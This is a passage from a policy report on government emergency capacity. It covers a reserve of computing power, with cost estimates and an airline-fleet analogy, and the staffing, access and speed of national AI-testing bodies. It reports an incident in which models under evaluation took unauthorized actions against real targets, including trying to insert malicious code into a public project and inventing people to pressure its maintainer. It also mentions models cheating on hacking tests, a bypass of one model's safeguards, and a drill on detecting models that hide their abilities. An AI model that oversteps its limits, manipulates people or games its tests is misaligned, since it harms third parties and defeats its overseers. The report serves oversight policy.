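The act's one prominent use for AI does not resolve these questions. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the act that required companies to report on their largest models and computing clusters. The order relied on the act's power to collect information, not its power to set priorities. Critics called it an overreach, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025 before any court had ruled on that claim.

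Participants in the 2024 exercise included the act in a list of laws that might help after the volcanic eruption, but Cohen and Patel do not analyze how it would apply. A reserve that relied on the act would also depend on Congress to keep renewing it, and the 2018 renewal of the main powers ran only to September 2025. Priority orders are best kept as a fallback in case a contract fails, because agreeing on terms beforehand avoids arguing about the law during an emergency.

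### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

The council compared its proposed reserve to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which American airlines promise aircraft to the military for use in a crisis. The Pentagon set it up in the early 1950s. Airlines keep the planes in normal commercial service. When called, they fly them with their own crews, usually within one to three days. The government pays for the flights and has activated the fleet three times: for the Gulf War in 1990 and 1991, for the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and for the evacuation from Afghanistan in 2021, when it called up 18 aircraft.

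Membership makes the airlines eligible for the Pentagon's peacetime passenger and cargo business, but they receive no standby fee. The cost of keeping the aircraft on call is therefore hidden in whatever extra the government pays by limiting that business to members.

A similar bargain with cloud companies looks feasible, because governments already buy a great deal from them. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, signed in 2022 with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, has a ceiling of $9 billion. Governments could limit future contracts to companies that pledge to supply a set number of GPUs on, say, 72 hours' notice. If an agency spent $1 billion a year on such contracts and the pledge raised prices by 3 percent, the reserve would cost $30 million a year.

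The comparison with airlines is weaker for customers. Passengers can take another flight if an airline cancels theirs, but a company that loses its servers may have to stop working. It might then move to a provider that had made no pledge, much as drug developers avoided the American vaccine centers because they feared the government would push them out. Cloud companies could limit the damage by pledging only the capacity they rent cheaply to customers who accept interruptions.

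### What three designs would cost

Suppose a government wants to be able to use 10,000 H100-class GPUs for three months, which comes to 21.9 million GPU-hours. The estimates below are illustrative and use round numbers close to 2025 prices:

- Renting one GPU costs $3 an hour.
- Owning one costs $50,000 for the chip and its share of the servers, network and building, spread over five years, plus $3,500 a year for electricity, staff and maintenance. The total is $13,500 a year.

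In the first design, which follows the blueprint, a public laboratory with 20,000 GPUs in daily use buys 4,000 more and commits to making 10,000 of the 24,000 available in an emergency. The extra GPUs cost $54 million a year, but the net cost of holding the reserve is lower because researchers use them. If that research is worth half of what the extra GPUs cost, the net cost is $27 million a year, and if it is worth the full amount, the net cost is zero.

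Researchers should gain computing time from this arrangement. The extra chips provide 35 million GPU-hours a year and each emergency takes away 21.9 million, so researchers would have a net loss only if emergencies happened more often than about once every seven or eight months.

The second design is a retainer with cloud companies. Keeping 10,000 rented chips idle would cost $263 million a year, which is hard to justify. The companies could instead rent the chips to customers who accept interruption in exchange for a discount, and the government would make up the difference:

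Yearly retainer = number of GPUs × 8,760 hours × hourly price × discount

If emergencies were rare and customers got three days' notice, they might accept a discount of 10 percent, which would make the retainer $26 million. If they insisted on a 50 percent discount, the retainer would be $131 million.

The third design is to buy computing power when the need arises. This costs nothing until then, and the three months would cost $66 million at the normal price. If a rush for chips tripled the price, the bill would be $197 million.

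| Design | Yearly holding cost | Bill for a three-month emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Owned machines in daily research use | $0 to $54m | Little, apart from delayed research |
| Cloud retainer, chips rented to interruptible customers | $26m to $131m | $66m |
| Cloud retainer, chips kept idle | $263m | Already paid |
| Buying at need | $0 | $66m to $197m, if chips are available |

The owned machines and both versions of the retainer would also need a program office and software platform like the blueprint's, which would cost about $4 million a year. The rental figures scale with the hourly price, so the retainers would cost a third less at $2 an hour.

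Avoiding delay is a better reason to pay a retainer than protection from high prices. Even the cheapest version, at $26 million a year, saves only $131 million when prices triple, so it would need an emergency with a price spike about every five years to pay for itself. If another pandemic like COVID-19 has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, then to break even the retainer must produce about $2.6 billion of benefits when one comes. Forecasters expected COVID-19 to cost the world $500 billion a month, a rate at which losses reach $2.6 billion in less than four hours.

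This argument for the retainer assumes that earlier access to chips would have ended the pandemic sooner. The consortium's record gives only modest support for this, since its projects added more to scientific understanding than to the immediate response. The case may be stronger in emergencies where a calculation, such as a forecast of where volcanic ash will fall, directly guides a decision.

### How computing power differs from shells and missiles

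The literature on computing reserves compares them with airlines, merchant ships and medical stockpiles, not munitions. This report's comparison with munitions is therefore an inference, and it mostly favors reserved computing power over a warm production line.

Commercial demand keeps the data centers busy, so governments don't have to place orders to keep them open. Their operators get constant practice and would notice a broken machine within hours, whereas BARDA's auditors had little to inspect at an idle vaccine plant. Unlike the Army's Stinger seekers, the same chips can simulate a virus one week and a gas leak the next, so the government doesn't have to guess which emergency will come.

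But chips make a very poor stockpile because a GPU loses most of its value in about five years as faster models replace it, whereas a steel shell can keep for decades. If the chip itself accounts for $30,000 of the $50,000 assumed above, 10,000 chips in a warehouse would lose $60 million a year in value. They would also need servers, a building and a power supply before anyone could use them.

Activating a computing reserve only moves existing chips from one user to another, whereas a warm missile line adds missiles to the world's supply. Making new chips and connecting them to power takes far longer than most emergencies allow. A reserve resembles the advance purchase agreements for flu vaccine in that it gives one buyer priority over others. It works well when the emergency user needs a small part of a large market, but badly when everyone needs more at once.

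Cloud computing can run short in an emergency. In March 2020, as offices closed, Microsoft restricted some new use of its Azure cloud in busy regions and said it would put hospitals and emergency services first. That shortage was brief, but a major cyberattack or a dangerous flaw in a widely used AI model could cause a worse one, because companies would want the same chips to defend themselves that the government needed for its response. When the White House asked for comments on the reserve, Hewlett Packard Enterprise noted that a disaster could also knock out some of the data centers the reserve relied on. Spreading the pledged computing power across regions and owners would reduce that risk.

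### Whether renting makes a reserve unnecessary

Anyone with a credit card can rent GPUs, and the consortium found plenty of computing power in two weeks without a reserve. A skeptic could reasonably conclude that the government should just keep some emergency money and rent what it needs.

The skeptic is right about small and medium needs. A team that wants 100 GPUs for a month would pay about $219,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, and no reserve could improve much on that. The skeptic is also right about idle chips, which are the most expensive design in the table and the first to become obsolete.

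The argument is weaker for a very large or sensitive job. Ten thousand GPUs wired together in one place are much harder to find at short notice than 10,000 scattered ones, and the companies that own such clusters tend to commit them to customers years ahead. Work on classified or medical data also requires security approvals, which take time to obtain whatever the budget. As participants in the 2024 exercise pointed out, the consortium is an unreliable precedent because its members were volunteers in an extraordinary situation. Companies may be less generous when their chips are scarce and their own customers are waiting.

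Governments could add most of what renting lacks at little cost by signing contracts in advance that fix prices, security terms and data access, and by securing a right to take over part of the machines they already own. A paid retainer is worth considering only for needs too large for these two measures to meet.

They would also have to test the arrangement. The 2024 exercise used worksheets and flip charts but no computers. A two-day drill that moved real users off 10,000 GPUs and ran an unfamiliar program in their place would take 480,000 GPU-hours, worth about $1.4 million at the assumed price. It would show how much of the promised capacity arrived within the notice period.

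## Government capacity to test AI models

To find out whether a new AI model is dangerous, a government needs computing power, access to the model, people who know how to draw out its abilities, tests that are still hard enough and a secure place to run them. Companies release new models every few months, so government testers get the regular practice that the idle American vaccine plants lacked. But their tests go out of date quickly, and in most countries a company can decline to hand over a model.

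### What testing a model requires

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the fullest official description of government testing of AI models, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, in October 2024. It sets out three levels of testing, and a worrying result at one level triggers the next. AISI called this an ideal it was still working toward.

| Level | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
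| Light | Automated questions and tasks | A few days, or 1 to 2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Adds manual work to draw out abilities, and some attempts by experts to cause misuse | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert attempts at misuse, sometimes with a study of human volunteers | Several weeks |

The volunteer studies measure "uplift", or how much better people do a task with the model than with ordinary tools such as internet search. They are slow and hard to design. The American testing center did not ask for public comment on a draft guide to them until November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

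Testers need more access than an ordinary customer gets. AISI asks for a version of the model not trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off the company's filters and train the model further, and regular talks with the company's engineers. Without these, a test may measure how readily the model refuses rather than what it could do for someone who bypassed the refusals.

AISI does most of its work before it gets access to a model. It designs and reviews its tests and drafts the form of the report in advance, so that it can start testing immediately. AISI says its first sets of tests took thousands of hours to build. Some tests have to stay secret, because a model trained on the answers will score too well. The Chinese company Z.ai claimed that its GLM-5.2 model was better at coding than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports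 that American officials found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

Automated testing still needs staff to examine how a model reached its score. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Computing costs are rising. AISI warned the same month that cheap tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

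### The British, American and European testing bodies

AISI has the largest published budget of the three, at £66 million a year. It lists more than 100 technical staff, plus its policy and operations teams, while The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) counts roughly 100 employees in all, recruited from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the institute had tested more than 30 leading models by the end of 2025. It relies on voluntary agreements with the companies.

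The American center, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its agreements with developers are also voluntary, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, by May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and could test in classified settings with experts from other agencies.

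It did this with about $15 million a year, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates. Part of that was a loan from a government technology fund. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would raise its funding to $27 million.

CAISI's role has been unstable. In June 2026 an executive order assigned the National Security Agency and other bodies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. It also asked companies to let the government examine new models for 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary and the order brought no new money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same month, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited press reports that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, and asked officials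 to let it publish where possible. Any such ban was partial or short, since the GLM-5.2 assessment came out in July.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The move may speed up decisions, but losing experienced managers from a center this small would hurt its daily work.

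The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which lets its AI Office evaluate general-purpose models. The office can do so when a company's written answers don't show whether it is complying, or to investigate a serious risk to the whole Union. It can demand access to the model, including source code, and appoint outside experts to test it. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act sets no minimum staff or budget for this work, and it does not require companies to submit each model for a government test before release.

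### Four urgent jobs in 2026

Several events in 2026 show how quickly the British and American teams could respond:

| Event | Response | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 | AISI published results on its hacking abilities | 6 days |
| The US restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12 | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards | 18 days until the US lifted the restrictions |
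| Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16 | CAISI assessed its abilities, security and safeguards | 22 days |
| AISI discovered on July 28 that models under test had attacked real targets | AISI stopped the tests and reviewed 122 runs | About an hour to contain, days to review |

AISI published its evaluation six days after the announcement in April. That looks impressively fast, and it owed a lot to preparation. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the institute had been building progressively harder hacking tests since 2023. The publication date, April 13, comes from a copy of AISI's feed. The institute may have started before the announcement, so the work may have taken longer than six days.

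American agencies were less ready for the same model. IFP reports that the White House hastily formed a task force, and that the agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from hackers still had no access to it weeks after its release.

The June case came closest to an emergency order. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government responded with export controls that barred foreigners from using the two models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that weaker models could also do everything the method exposed. It adds that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Without its own testers, the government would have had to take either Anthropic's or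 Amazon's word, or leave the models switched off. According to DW, the government also asked OpenAI that month to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

CAISI therefore had to test the Fable 5 safeguards and GLM-5.2 at the same time, and in July it joined AISI in assessing another Chinese model, Kimi K3. That assessment was preliminary and covered only hacking. Narrowing the tests this way is sensible in a rush, but it leaves other dangers unexamined.

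#### The July incident at AISI

The July incident created urgent work and reduced AISI's ability to do it. The institute had given models a hacking exercise with open internet access and the companies' filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorized actions that models took against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

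The behavior was contained about an hour after it was discovered, but it had begun three days earlier, on July 25. AISI's general security monitoring caught it because the exercise had no monitoring of its own. The institute then stopped all related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. It also briefed the national cybersecurity agency, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. OpenAI, whose model took the other two actions, learned of them on August 3.

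The follow-up work lasted much longer. AISI described new security measures on October 1 and was still publishing its analysis of the models' behavior on October 23. The work also produced a new test for attacks of this kind, which AISI had run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September 28. A team with no regular work would have found it much harder to develop a test from an accident in two months. Still, emergency plans should assume that an incident may take the testers' own systems out of service just when officials want answers.

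### A minimum sustaining rate for testing

The relevant minimum for a testing team is the technical one, the lowest rate of work that preserves the team's skill. The break-even formula for factories does not apply, because the team sells nothing and the government pays all its fixed costs. This report's own proposed measure of the rate of work is the number of full evaluations one team completes each year. A full evaluation means taking a new leading model, with its safeguards off, through all three of AISI's levels.

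Spending per model would be a poor measure of testing capacity. AISI tested about 14 models a year up to the end of 2025, or £4.7 million per model at its current budget. If CAISI's count began around November 2024, when it published a joint test with AISI, CAISI has done about 27 evaluations a year for roughly $0.6 million each. The gap mostly reflects what each body counts as an evaluation and how much other research it does.

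One way to set the minimum is to require each team to test at least one new leading model in the time that AI abilities take to double. Neither its tests nor its knowledge would then fall more than one doubling behind:

Minimum evaluations per team per year = 12 / months for abilities to double

AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, and later models exceeded that trend. If the minimum is one evaluation per doubling, AISI would need to run two a year at the slower pace and three at the faster one, rounding up.

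The most a team can do depends on how long it spends keeping its tests current:

Maximum evaluations per team per year = (working weeks − weeks spent on tests) / weeks per evaluation

A hypothetical team of ten that works 46 weeks a year and spends 22 of them updating tests has 24 weeks left for evaluations. If a full evaluation takes four weeks, the team can do six a year. If three are enough to keep it in practice, it has 12 weeks to spare for emergencies. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000 a year, including overhead, so the team costs $3.5 million a year, of which the spare weeks account for about $0.9 million. The actual cost of keeping this spare capacity is lower because the staff can do research in those weeks.

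A center with one such team each for hacking, chemical and biological weapons, autonomous behavior and safeguards would need 40 technical staff, costing $14 million. Adding IFP's allowances for other overhead, contractors and computing brings the total to about $18 million, already more than CAISI's budget.

Yearly totals also don't show the hardest problem, which is that releases cluster. If two leading models arrive in the same month, each team can finish evaluating only one of them within the 30 days that the executive order allows. Evaluating both would take only eight of a team's 24 testing weeks a year, but the team cannot save unused weeks for a month when two models arrive.

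#### How quickly the tests wear out

A team could free up time by neglecting its tests, but the tests would become less useful as models improve. Suppose the hardest task in a set would take a human expert 16 times as long as the tasks that models can now complete. The length of task that models can complete must double four times to reach it, which would take 32 months if it doubles every eight months and about 19 months if it doubles every 4.7 months.

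IFP's budget is weak in assuming that tests can run for many years without major updates, freeing engineers for other work. The Decoder reports that in 2026 a version of Mythos completed all of AISI's simulated cyberattacks. By July the institute was already comparing an existing simulation with a new one. Tests that give credit for partial progress, as AISI recommends, last longer because they show how close a model is to a dangerous ability. But test builders still look like a permanent expense, much as a missile program always has some part going out of production.

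### Ways to add capacity

The simplest option is a larger permanent team. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $26 million a year to do a limited version of its job and $84 million to do all of it. About $14 million of the $84 million would go to monitoring the field and running evaluations, and $25 million to developing tests and standards. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to put CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, and that the White House science director has told Congress CAISI would benefit from more resources.

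Money may not be enough, because AI companies want to hire the same people. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 in its estimate and expects that senior researchers will need more than the ordinary federal pay scale allows. Companies can also reassign staff faster than the government can. In the month before Fable 5's release, Anthropic transferred staff from other teams to double the number working on its safeguards.

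A second option is to retain outside evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that tests models, has been hiring with the help of donors, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). AISI planned to have METR review the July incident. A retainer would buy a set number of weeks of an evaluator's time at short notice. It should also pay for at least one real evaluation a year, so that the government knows the evaluator can do the work.

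There are few outside evaluators, and they serve AI companies as well as governments. The testing firm Irregular has worked with AISI on research. Its setup errors were also behind incidents with models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a headline on the page of ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A government that retained a firm like this could lose its help in the incident the government was preparing for, or find that several companies had first claim on the firm's staff.

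#### A reserve of cleared experts

Governments could also keep a list of experts at universities, companies and other agencies who already have security clearances and agree to serve for a few weeks in an emergency. NIST already runs a task force of specialists from across government, the EU can appoint members of its scientific panel as testers, and American law allows temporary transfers from universities and between agencies. IFP considers such transfers a stopgap that would not be enough to run even a limited CAISI. That objection is fair if transfers are the whole staff, but weaker if they only add staff when demand peaks.

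In the same invented example, a reserve of 40 experts who each trained with the center for three weeks a year would cost about $0.9 million a year at the same rate of pay. Calling them all up for four weeks would cost another $1.2 million and could double the center's staff for that time. Hiring 40 more permanent employees would cost $14 million every year. The estimate for the reserve leaves out the cost of clearances and assumes that employers charge nothing extra for releasing staff at short notice.

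The training weeks are essential because an AI tester's knowledge may be out of date within a year, whereas Raytheon's retirees could teach workers to build the Stinger after many years because the missile had hardly changed. Shared software would also help, since a reservist who learned it could work in either country. AISI's testing program, Inspect, is free for anyone to use, and CAISI used it to run a public hacking test on GLM-5.2. Taylor, who set up the American center and now runs an AI company, argues for public, standardized testing tools of this kind in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026).

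Conflicts of interest are harder to solve. Many of the best candidates work for the companies whose models they would test, or for those companies' rivals. A reserve could bar them from testing models made by their employer or its rivals, but because the field is small, that might leave few people for a given emergency.

#### Exercises

National testing bodies have practiced together, including in a joint exercise on AI agents that AISI reported in July 2025. The exercise was meant to improve testing methods, not to see how fast the teams could respond.

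A readiness drill could use a format that AISI has already tried for research. In December 2025 it published the results of a game in which testers tried to detect whether models were hiding their abilities. In the drill, one group would secretly give an openly available model a dangerous skill and hand it to the testers without warning. Officials would time how long the testers took to find and report the skill. They could also make half the staff unavailable or switch off the main computer system, which was partly switched off in July. Using an open model means the drill would not need any company's permission.

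### Whether companies will supply the models

A well-staffed team can still lack access to the models it needs to test. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out, according to ITPro, which cites the Financial Times. Similar American organizations did get access. Anthropic had not explained the decision, and British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist. A short time earlier, OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

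Regular practice is therefore less secure than the flow of new models suggests, especially outside the United States. A team that loses early access can still test models after release, and can download open ones such as GLM-5.2 to run on its own servers. It would maintain its skills that way, but it could not warn the government before a dangerous model reached the public.

The American government has leverage beyond its voluntary agreements, since it forced two models off the market in June. Anthropic afterwards promised earlier access for designated government partners, staff to work beside the testers and significant computing power. These offers are useful in an emergency, but they make the testers more dependent on a company they are supposed to check. The EU's right to demand access avoids this problem for models on its market. A government without such a law could at least write access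 terms into its contracts for AI services.

### Whether outside auditors make public testing unnecessary

If companies hired independent auditors for every major model, the auditors could take over much of the routine testing, and the companies would pay for it. Governments would probably still need staff who can do more than read the auditors' reports. Auditors would draw on the same small pool of specialists, so testing capacity would grow more slowly than the number of contracts.

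Governments have to do some of the testing themselves. AISI points out that government testers can use secret intelligence about who might misuse a model and how, which a private auditor would rarely see. Officials also need to assess models for which no company has ordered an audit, such as a Chinese model that anyone can download. AISI warned in 2024 that the science was too young for any outside test to certify a model as safe. An auditor's approval is therefore a judgment, and someone in government must be able to question it.

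A larger public team would run more dangerous models with their safeguards off, and the July incident showed that even an experienced institute can lose control of a test. CRS adds that a central store of sensitive details about models would be a target for hackers. Both risks are reasons to spend part of any new budget on containment and live monitoring before increasing the number of tests.
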